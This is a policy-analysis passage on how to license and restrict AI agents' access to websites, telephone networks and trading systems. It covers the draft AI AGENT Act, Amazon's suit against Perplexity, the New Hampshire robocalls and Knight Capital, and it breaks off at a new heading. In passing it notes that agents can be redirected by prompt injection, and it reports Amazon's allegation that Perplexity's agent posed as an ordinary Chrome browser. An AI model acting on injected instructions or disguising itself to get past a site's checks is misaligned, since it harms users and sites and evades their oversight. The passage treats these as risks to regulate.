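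The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would let users of large online platforms appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and manage settings for them on the same terms as a user. A platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The agent's authority would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.

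An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface. Users who run an agent only for their own use would have to register too. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft leaves unclear whether the agent may operate in the meantime.

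This is registration rather than licensing, because nobody has to approve the agent first. The system could become more like licensing over time. The FTC could remove providers that break their duties and could set the "authorized scope of delegated access" for particular commercial settings. It could naturally use the second power to set grades of access, such as letting an agent read a bank's site but not pay on it. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, also refers to an environment swift enough to "approve" new services.

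A registered agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep real-time records. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without express permission. No contract could waive these duties, nearly all of which protect the user. To address harm to other people and businesses, the draft relies mostly on the platforms' own security standards and on a working group of federal agencies that would develop proposals.

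Platforms would have to admit registered agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". They could charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost, complexity and risk. They could refuse an agent that was unregistered, had repeatedly facilitated fraud or had lost its user's consent. They could also refuse one that failed their published security standards, but would then have to report the reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported. When assessing fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

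Under ControlAI's rule, a connection would be unlawful if the regulator objected, even if the website consented. Warner's rule would let a large website refuse a registered agent only on one of the permitted grounds. The two rules could coexist, with a regulator banning the most dangerous connections and a register covering the rest.

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares the duty to admit agents with the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which made American telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes similar duties on large platforms, but it has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. Goodman also worries that if the FTC ran a register of agents, officials could remove agents for political reasons, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the President's power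 to dismiss independent commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

### Should users have a right to send an agent?

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue more generally that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an agent. In their view, the agent exercises the user's right rather than one of its own, as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. Blocking the agent therefore blocks the user. They also compare the agent to a web browser, which a site should not be able to choose for its visitors.

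One objection is that a site can forbid a subscriber to lend her password to a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have bought a subscription, whereas an agent would not have. This seems right about the agent but less so about the company that provides it, which might use the agent's visits to gather training data or steer purchases. Pattison and colleagues would treat this as a breach of the agent's authority, but a website would find it hard to detect.

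A platform that wanted to restrict agents would have to show a concrete risk and pass three tests:

1. The restriction must actually serve its stated aim.
2. No milder restriction would achieve the same aim.
3. The costs must not outweigh the benefits.

Acceptable reasons for a platform to restrict AI agents include fraud, overloaded servers, the privacy of third parties and, in exceptional cases, the protection of spaces meant for people, such as support groups. Protecting the platform's own rival agent would not qualify, and lost advertising revenue might not either, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. Agents can overload servers because an agent answering one query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor, according to platforms that spoke to Pattison and colleagues.

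American courts have begun to consider a narrower question, whether a website can block an AI agent that acts for one of its customers. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. A federal judge barred the agent from the site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The court held that the users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal computer-hacking law (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). It wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects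 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling fits the delegation argument but does not establish a right to use agents. It concerns a temporary ban under particular hacking statutes, and the lawsuit continues. Sites can also forbid agents in their terms of service, as Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* do. The court's reasoning suggests that, under a licensing scheme, the person or firm directing the agent would be the one who needs permission to connect.

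The security objection is that a user can delegate a right but can't guarantee how the agent will use it. Agents misread instructions, and strangers can redirect them by prompt injection. Davis Wright Tremaine also asks how much compulsory access would enlarge a platform's attack surface, the points where an intruder could try to get in, and notes that S. 5051 does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Sites that let anyone edit or order were usually designed for people working at human speed. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers soon banned it, but hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who check the articles.

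Pattison and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and say that their principle covers only authenticated agents acting within their users' instructions. That leaves out agents that stray from their instructions, which cause most of the worry. But they let platforms rely on safety tests as well as past incidents, so a site would not have to wait for a break-in before acting. Their presumption is convincing where an agent reads public prices or places a small order that the seller can cancel. It is much weaker for large transfers of money or control of other people's data, where the harm from one successful attack could outweigh years of convenience.

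### Who could check a licence

The host, whoever runs the computer an AI agent works on, is best placed to restrict the agent's internet access because it can see every outgoing connection and block requests that aren't on an allow-list before they leave the machine. Cloud companies could require a licence before hosting an agent, and the developer of a rented model could check for one before answering the agent's requests. But an operator that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware is its own host, so nobody independent checks the agent's access unless controls are built into the chips.

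A network provider, such as a broadband company, could cut off a customer or block a destination. Encryption hides the contents of most web traffic from the provider, but it can usually tell which site a customer is contacting and how much data is moving. It generally can't tell whether a company's purchasing manager or its AI purchasing agent opened a page, because both use the same office connection.

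A website can monitor what a visitor does and demand proof of a licence before accepting an order, but it protects only itself. Its incentives are also mixed, since a large shop may want to exclude a rival's agent for commercial reasons. Small sites could leave the checks to companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many sites. Older methods of spotting automated visitors are becoming less effective. According to Pattison and colleagues, sites used to look for inhuman request rates and suspicious network addresses, and relied on a file called robots.txt in which a site asks automated visitors to stay away. Newer agents can operate a normal browser where the user is already logged in. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

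For a website to check a licence, the agent would need a reliable way to identify itself. The wholesaler might obtain a digital credential for its agent, listing the firm, the permitted sites and actions, and an expiry date. The agent would sign each request with a secret key. The website would verify the signature with the matching public key, then check the licensing authority's register to see whether the licence was still valid. If the manager withdrew her permission or the authority suspended the licence, the next check would fail. Both sides would keep a record of what the agent did.

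Much of the technology already exists. Pattison and colleagues suggest building on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their account at another. On sites that a person could have visited anonymously, they would let an agent prove that someone had authorised it without revealing who. Warner's draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, 180 days to identify or write standards for limited credentials, registration checks, immediate revocation and records. Dey and Viradecha (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that an agent created on one cloud platform may be unable to prove its identity on another, which is why common standards matter. Records are a harder problem because, as Goodman notes, nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent acted as it did, and harm from several interacting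 agents may be impossible to trace to one of them.

A larger weakness is that identification works only for agents that use it, so an unlicensed agent can show no credential and pass for a person. S. 5051 leaves this gap open. Davis Wright Tremaine describe it as creating a separate "door" for agents, and note that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and enter as the user. To close the gap, websites would have to make every visitor who showed no credential prove they were human, which would take up ordinary users' time and reduce their privacy.

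### The purchasing agent's connection

Neither proposal would affect the bicycle wholesaler much. ControlAI's regulator would probably not restrict the wholesaler's agent. Under the AI AGENT Act, the wholesaler might have to register if the agent bought through a marketplace as large as Amazon, and the marketplace would then have to admit the agent. The forty suppliers are far too small for the Act to cover, so each could still refuse the agent access.

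A licence that used the six grades would affect the agent much more. Its telephone calls need separate treatment, but its other jobs depend directly on the grade.

| Grade | Comparing prices | Hedging and publishing the price list | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Only prices that the manager enters | A person does both | Bad advice |
| Stored copy, refreshed each morning | Yes, but stock may change during the day | A person does both | Advice based on old prices |
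| Read-only browsing | Yes, for public prices | A person does both | Leaks of customer or price data |
| Allow-list, without logins | Yes, for public prices at known suppliers | A person does both | Smaller leaks, to listed sites |
| Logged-in action on named sites | Yes, including trade prices | Yes | Wrong orders, hedges or published prices |
| Unrestricted | Yes, and it can find new suppliers | Yes | All of these, on any site |

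The stored copy works surprisingly well. A simple program could save the suppliers' public pages at six each morning, and the agent could compare them without contacting anyone. The firm would lose access to trade prices that require a login, and it might sometimes order a part that had sold out since the pages were saved.

If the wholesaler wanted the agent to finish its work unaided, a sensible licence would combine grades. The agent could read the forty suppliers' sites, edit the price list on the firm's own site and use its account with the broker, and a firewall would block every other destination. The manager would have to find any new supplier herself and add its site to the permitted list. These restrictions would greatly reduce the risk of a leak and prevent a hijacked agent from contacting strangers. They would not stop a hedge with an extra zero, because the broker is a permitted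 destination and the firewall can't detect that an order is too large. The firm would also need to limit the size of each trade.

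## How could an AI system's access to the telephone network be restricted?

A firewall that limits the purchasing agent to approved websites does little to limit whom it telephones, because the agent can call almost any telephone in the world through the internet calling service, which is a single approved destination. A regulator would therefore need to make telephone access a separate permission from the grades of internet access.

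A phone call also interrupts people, who have to respond before they can check anything, whereas they can choose when to read a web page. Consumer groups told regulators, in a filing quoted in Common Dreams' *'The Risk Here Is Severe'*, that many small businesses have to answer every call in case it is a customer. Callers can also deceive people by using software to clone the voice of a relative or a politician, and an AI system can hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. In KSAT's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warns that such a system could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information.

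### The existing American rules

The United States has no licence for AI callers, but it regulates artificial voices, caller ID and telephone carriers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts robocalls, which are automated calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. Callers need the recipient's prior express consent to use such a voice in a non-emergency call to a mobile phone or, with some exceptions, in a call to a home line (Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024)).

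On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, applied its restrictions on calls that use artificial voices to AI. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling by the FCC, interprets existing law to count AI-generated human voices as "artificial". Telemarketers need written consent to make calls with these voices, even if a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

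The consent rule covers calls to residential and mobile lines, so the purchasing agent probably doesn't need consent to ring a supplier's office landline. It does need consent to ring the supplier's owner on a mobile phone, even if the owner uses that phone for business.

Carriers must take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers and keep illegal calls off their networks. They must also file details of their business and their precautions in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers may accept calls directly only from other carriers listed there. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The database is closer to a register than a licence, although a carrier that the FCC removes from it loses access to the network.

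Finally, carriers must authenticate caller ID, because callers can easily display a false number, a practice known as spoofing. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) gives the definitions:

- **A, or full attestation**, means that the carrier put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
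- **B, or partial attestation**, means that the carrier can identify the customer but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C, or gateway attestation**, means that the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad.

The grade is evidence of who is calling, not of whether the caller is honest or human, so an AI system calling from its operator's own number could properly receive an A.

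### One call, step by step

Suppose that the law required a licence for AI callers, and a firm without one set up an agent to sell insurance by telephone. There would be several opportunities to stop it:

1. The firm opens an account with a carrier and obtains a number. The carrier could ask whether an AI system will use the line, and refuse service if the firm has no licence.
2. The agent places a call, and the carrier signs it. Before signing, the carrier could check that the firm's licence was still valid. It could also block an account that kept ringing the same number.
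3. The call passes through other carriers. They must reject traffic that comes directly from an unlisted carrier, but they know little about that carrier's individual customers.
4. The recipient's carrier verifies the signature and uses the grade, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or mark it as suspicious. An A makes both less likely.
5. The recipient answers and hears the sales pitch. She can hang up or ask the firm not to call again, but by then the agent has had a chance to persuade her.
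6. If she complains, investigators can trace the call back from carrier to carrier. The FCC can then fine those responsible or cut off a carrier.

The first step is the most promising. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) describes originating carriers as best placed to prevent illegal calls, because they can screen customers before any call goes out. But none of the current checks would show whether the caller was a machine. A carrier might notice an account making hundreds of calls at once, but an AI agent making one call at a time would look much like a salesperson. The licence would therefore depend heavily on the firm's honesty when it opened the account.

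### The New Hampshire robocalls

The best-known American case shows how these checks can fail. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who voted in the primary could still vote in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a street magician he knew made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs software. Kramer chose a caller ID number that belonged to the treasurer of a group urging people to write in Biden's name. CyberScoop identifies her as Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic official. A calling company, Voice Broadcasting, then placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. The message gave Sullivan's number for opting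 out, so confused voters called her.

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed the number. But an industry traceback group identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier where many of the calls began. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting had used. By 7 February Life had named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer, but the primary had taken place fifteen days earlier.

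Lingo had originated 3,978 of the calls and signed every one with an A. It relied on a one-page form from 2021 on which Life had ticked a box promising to verify its customers' numbers. The FCC found no evidence that Lingo had checked whether Life could use Sullivan's number. Lingo later reported that it had signed 13,235 calls showing that number, but the FCC did not have time to verify this before proposing a fine.

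The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was serious. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, which settled for $1 million. Lingo also had to confirm customers' identities and lines of business from independent records. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), it could give A-level attestation only to calls from numbers it had supplied. A jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression, though KSAT reports that he also faced civil damages.

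The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, not for cloning a voice, so the fine could have been the same if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The case also involved no AI agent. Kramer used AI to make one recording, and people arranged the calls, so the case is weak evidence of how well carriers could supervise a system that decides for itself whom to call. But it does show that a licence check would achieve very little if carriers accepted a customer's ticked box as proof.

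### Rules and enforcement in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted 3–0 to seek comments on a proposal for much stricter customer checks. Carriers might have to verify a customer's name, address, government identification and alternative telephone numbers before providing service (*FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* (2026)). They would keep these records for four years after the customer left and check them again if warning signs appeared (DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026)). The FCC also proposed penalties for each call, and asked whether to protect carriers from liability if they use effective AI or automated screening (Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026)).

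Further proposals in May and July would require carriers to investigate the companies that pass calls to them, and would make it harder for a carrier removed from the database to return. These proposals would make identity checks more reliable but would not create a licence for AI callers.

The FCC has become fairly vigorous in enforcing its rules against carriers. On 13 November 2026 it removed eight from the database for ignoring requests to trace suspected illegal calls, which carriers must answer within 24 hours. Other carriers had two days to block their traffic. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026). That is a large number compared with the 11,000 filings, but it is unclear from this total how many of those companies carried illegal calls and how many merely neglected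 their paperwork.

In August the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. It argued that the consent rule restricts political speech and that AI could help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Opponents feared a surge in deceptive calls. On 20 October the FCC said it had no plans to propose such changes before the November midterm elections (Cole, 2026, *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*).

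### Consent, disclosure or a licence

A consent rule lets the recipient decide whether to allow a call. It is relatively easy to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to prove that the message was false. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They were fined about $5.1 million under the TCPA, according to KSAT. But a consent rule gives the recipient little protection once she has agreed, because a company could obtain her permission lawfully and then connect her to a manipulative sales agent.

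A disclosure rule would require the system to say at the start of each call that it is a machine. The FCC's rules require callers who use an artificial or recorded voice to give their identity and telephone number, which is different from disclosing that the caller is a machine. The European Union's AI Act comes closer by requiring developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

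Requiring AI callers to disclose that they are machines would put little burden on honest callers, but criminals would ignore the rule. Where callers did comply, disclosure would work well against impersonation, since few people would mistake a self-declared machine for the president. It would do less against persuasion, because a listener can know that she is talking to a machine and still believe what it says.

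An operator licence could control what the other two rules miss. It could limit how often a system rings the same number, forbid cloned voices without the speaker's permission, and require call records and a quick way to switch the system off. The authority could also suspend the licence without waiting for each recipient to complain. The disadvantage, as with other operator licences, is the number of firms to supervise, since far more might use AI callers than the thousands of carriers that the FCC already struggles to supervise.

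These rules would have different effects on the purchasing agent that calls one supplier two hundred times in an afternoon. The consent rule probably wouldn't apply if the supplier used an office landline. Under a disclosure rule, the supplier would hear two hundred announcements. A licence condition allowing five calls a day to any one number would stop the calls after the fifth, provided the carrier enforced it automatically.

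A reasonable compromise would keep the consent rule, require disclosure from all AI callers and require licences only from operators that make many calls. If the threshold were 1,000 calls a day, for example, the wholesaler would not need a licence but an operation like Kramer's would. Carriers could apply the repeat-call limit to everyone. The plan would need good identity checks, because some operators would try to stay below the threshold by splitting their calls among several accounts.

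### The cost to lawful callers

Many automated calls are useful, including appointment reminders, fraud alerts and warnings about power cuts. Even a simple consent rule can block calls people want. Under the FCC's "revoke all" rule, a customer who opted out after a payment reminder could also stop receiving fraud alerts from the same company. Under new rules effective 25 November 2026, callers may limit an opt-out to the type of call that prompted it (Dickinson Wright, *FCC Modifies Revocation Request Rules For Informational Robocalls*, 2026). The FCC also widened an exemption that lets banks warn customers about fraud without prior consent.

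If a small clinic had to apply for a licence to use an automated telephone reminder service, it might stop using the service, and some patients would then miss appointments. The clinic would not have to apply if the service's supplier held one licence for all its customers.

Any rule for AI callers should exempt people who speak for themselves through a device. A person whose disability prevents her from speaking may type words for a synthetic voice to read aloud. A restriction on "artificial" voices, read literally, could cover her calls even though she chooses every word. A disclosure rule could make her say that she is a machine, which would be false and might lead people to hang up. The FCC is seeking comments on modernising its accessibility rules (National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026)), which could be an opportunity to settle how the rules treat these callers.

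### Foreign carriers and internet calls

An unlicensed operator could hire a calling service abroad. The American carrier that received the call would usually have no relationship with the caller, so it could give the call only a C, the lowest attestation level. The carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the foreign carrier is not sending a high volume of illegal traffic, but a small operation could escape notice. *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026) describes the FCC's October 2025 proposal to label calls from abroad. A label would warn recipients but also make legitimate foreign callers look suspicious.

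On 19 November 2026 the FCC tightened access to American telephone numbers. It adopted new certification duties for internet telephone companies but only proposed a presumption against listed firms (Trading Center's *FCC e telecomunicazioni Cina-USA, controlli sui numeri telefonici*), although Reuters' *China opposes ban on Chinese telecoms' direct access to US phone numbers* (2026) presents the decision as a ban on three Chinese carriers. The FCC estimated that certification would take each company about two hours and cost $192. Restricting access to numbers does not prevent spoofing, because a caller can display a number that belongs to someone else (BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* (2026)).

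Calls that never enter the telephone network are harder to cover. Internet calling services that connect to ordinary telephones count as voice services under American law, so their providers must follow the carrier rules. The legal definition starts with services that connect to the public telephone network and use North American numbers. A voice call between two users of a messaging app does neither, so it probably falls outside the definition. An AI system with an account on such an app could call people without a telephone carrier, so a regulator would have to restrict those calls through the system's permission to use the internet.

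## What do existing trading rules show about licensing automated systems?

Regulators have much more experience with trading programs than with AI callers. A program normally has to reach a stock exchange through a broker, a licensed firm that passes orders to the exchange and is responsible for them. A broker's role is much like a telephone carrier's, but a broker has a stronger reason to check its customers because it may have to cover their trades if they cannot pay.

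### How a firm checks an order

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade securities directly on an exchange or similar system, including those that let customers use their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

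The broker's software must check each order before sending it, and reject orders that have an implausible size or price, look like duplicates, or would take the customer's or the broker's total over a preset limit. If a customer has a limit of $50,000 and $40,000 of orders waiting, the software should reject a further order for $20,000, whether a person or a program sent it. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

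The European Union's rules are more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive that governs investment firms, has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulators of the exchanges it uses. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the algorithm, although its national regulator can demand a description of the strategy and its limits. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what the firm must do:

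1. Test the algorithm away from the live market, and check that it works with the exchange's systems.
2. Release it cautiously, with limits on the number and value of its orders and on the markets it uses.
3. Check every order against a price range, a maximum size and a maximum number of messages. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff turns it back on.
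4. Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
5. Keep a kill switch that can immediately cancel every order that has not yet traded.

A kill switch cannot reverse a completed trade. If a program buys a million shares by mistake, the firm still owns them after someone presses the switch, so the limits on orders matter more than the switch.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, also licenses people. Brokers' staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, and must also pass an exam.

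### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different markets. In late July Knight installed new router code for a scheme the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. A technician copied it to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg, so the new orders restarted it on that server.

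Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

The fault, triggered by 212 customer orders, caused the router to make more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 other companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight eventually lost about $10.2 million for each minute of the malfunction.

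Knight had several chances to prevent or shorten the malfunction. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

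The most important missing controls were simple. No system compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Staff had to watch a screen that showed positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and lagged when trading was heavy.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule and required it to hire an independent consultant. Knight had lost that much about every 70 seconds on average, so the losses were a far greater deterrent than the fine.

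The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply. This was not the certification the rule required, though he believed that Knight's controls did comply. A licence that depended on the same kind of certificate would probably not have prevented the accident.

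### What a limit would have saved

Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so it lost roughly seven cents on each dollar. If the positions grew steadily, they increased by about $2.5 million a second. The estimates below assume that software blocked all further orders as soon as the positions reached a limit, and that Knight still lost seven cents on the dollar.

| Limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
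|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Less than 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No enforced limit | Not applicable | $460 million |

These figures are rough, since trading was probably uneven and small positions are usually cheaper to sell than large ones. The $2 million account also held shares from other sources, so a strict limit might have interrupted ordinary business. But Knight could have set the limit fifty times higher and still avoided about 98% of the loss. A limit on losses would have been less reliable, because the full loss might not have been clear until Knight sold the shares.

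An enforced limit would have worked even if nobody at Knight understood what the router was doing. This is encouraging for controlling AI systems, whose behaviour is often hard to explain.

### Registration and source code

In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required certain firms that use trading algorithms to register, even if they traded only their own money. These firms would have had to keep their source code and produce it on request, without a subpoena (a formal legal demand for evidence). The rule would also have required risk controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange.

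The CFTC narrowed the plan in November 2016. Registration would have applied to firms that traded an average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which would have added about 50 firms. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Revisions to Proposed Reg AT*, officials could have seen source code only after a majority vote of the commissioners. The new version would have required controls at two levels rather than three. One CFTC commissioner still objected that firms using software from outside suppliers would have no workable way to comply. Firms that rent an AI model would have a similar problem, because they have neither its code nor its parameters.

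The CFTC's commissioners voted three to two in 2020 to withdraw the plan, known as Regulation Automated Trading. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), chairman Heath Tarbert criticised the plan's assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also argued that it would have locked in a list of controls from 2015 while technology kept changing. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the plan's provision for access to source code "likely unconstitutional".

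Two commissioners dissented. Rostin Behnam said that the amount of data generated by activity in one futures market had reportedly increased tenfold in autumn 2019, and he thought compulsory limits on messages could well have prevented the increase. The exchange raised its penalties only afterwards. Dan Berkovitz accepted that parts of Regulation AT might have gone too far but thought its efforts to identify and control risks were worth keeping.

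The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) took a lighter approach that lets exchanges decide how to meet its requirements, as long as their methods are reasonable. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions. They must also apply risk controls to all electronic orders and report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

The source-code provision would have achieved less than its supporters hoped. At Knight, the new code worked on seven servers and the accident came from old code on the eighth, so an inspector who read the new code would have missed the fault. Like New York's A3356, a rule limited to source code would not cover a language model's parameters, which AI companies would probably defend as fiercely as trading firms defended their code.

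India has gone further than the United States. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, requires a broker to get an exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers to ordinary investors and for any change to an approved algorithm. Each order from an algorithm must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, and the exchange can use a kill switch to stop that algorithm alone. The supplier of the algorithm acts as the broker's agent, and the broker handles all complaints.

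Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if the algorithms exceed a set number of orders per second. They register through their broker, and may share a registered algorithm with close family but not with other investors. Exchanges can quickly approve algorithms with disclosed rules that anyone can reproduce. SEBI calls the rest "black box" algorithms, and their suppliers must register as research analysts, keep a detailed report on each algorithm and register it again whenever its logic changes.

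Brokers and suppliers asked for more time, so SEBI (2025) postponed applying the rules in full until 1 April 2026. It is too early to tell whether the approvals prevent losses.

| | United States, Market Access Rule | European Union, MiFID II and RTS 6 | India, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the orders | Broker | Trading firm; also the broker if a client uses its connection | Broker |
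| Approval of the algorithm before use | No | No, but the firm notifies its regulator | Yes, by the exchange |
| Main limits | Customer's and broker's totals, order size and price, duplicates | Order size, price, number of messages, repeated trades | Existing broker and exchange limits, plus approval of each algorithm |
| Kill switch | Not specified in the rule | Trading firm must have one | Exchange can stop a single algorithm |

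### Speed bumps, auctions and halts

Some markets deliberately slow trading. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). This protects orders whose price follows the best price in the wider market. Without the delay, a fast trader who saw the price change elsewhere could trade at the old price before IEX had updated the order. IEX updates these orders without the delay, so their price has already changed by the time the trader's order arrives.

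Studies of such "speed bumps" have reached different conclusions. Edwin Hu, then an economist at the SEC, studied IEX's 2016 change from a private trading venue to a full exchange and found no sign of harm to the wider market. In 2015 a Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds but exempted some traders' standing offers. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, concluded that this raised other investors' costs because the exempt traders could withdraw their offers when they saw a large order coming. Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no effect on market-wide trading costs. A delay that applies only to some traders can give the others an advantage, whether or not it harms the market as a whole.

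A batch auction collects orders for a short time and matches them together at one price, so being a microsecond faster makes almost no difference. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, suggested holding one every tenth of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied large British shares and found that traders raced to exploit an out-of-date price about once a minute in each stock. They estimated, without a trial of batch auctions, that ending these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

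In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Behnam's dissent on Regulation AT quotes an official report that attributed the crash to the interaction between a large automated sale and other trading algorithms. When software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused all trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, buyers returned and prices soon began to recover. The pause probably helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

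Halts can also make matters worse. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide trading halts and abandoned them within days, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped.

A delay only prevents mistakes if someone can use the time to catch them. A speed bump like IEX's, which delays orders by 350 microseconds, would not have helped Knight, because the router would have made the same trades slightly later. Disconnecting the router after one minute, and keeping it disconnected until engineers found the fault, could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Holding an AI system's outputs for a day would be a delay about 250 million times longer than IEX's, so the speed bump studies are a poor guide to its effects.

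### What changes with a general-purpose agent

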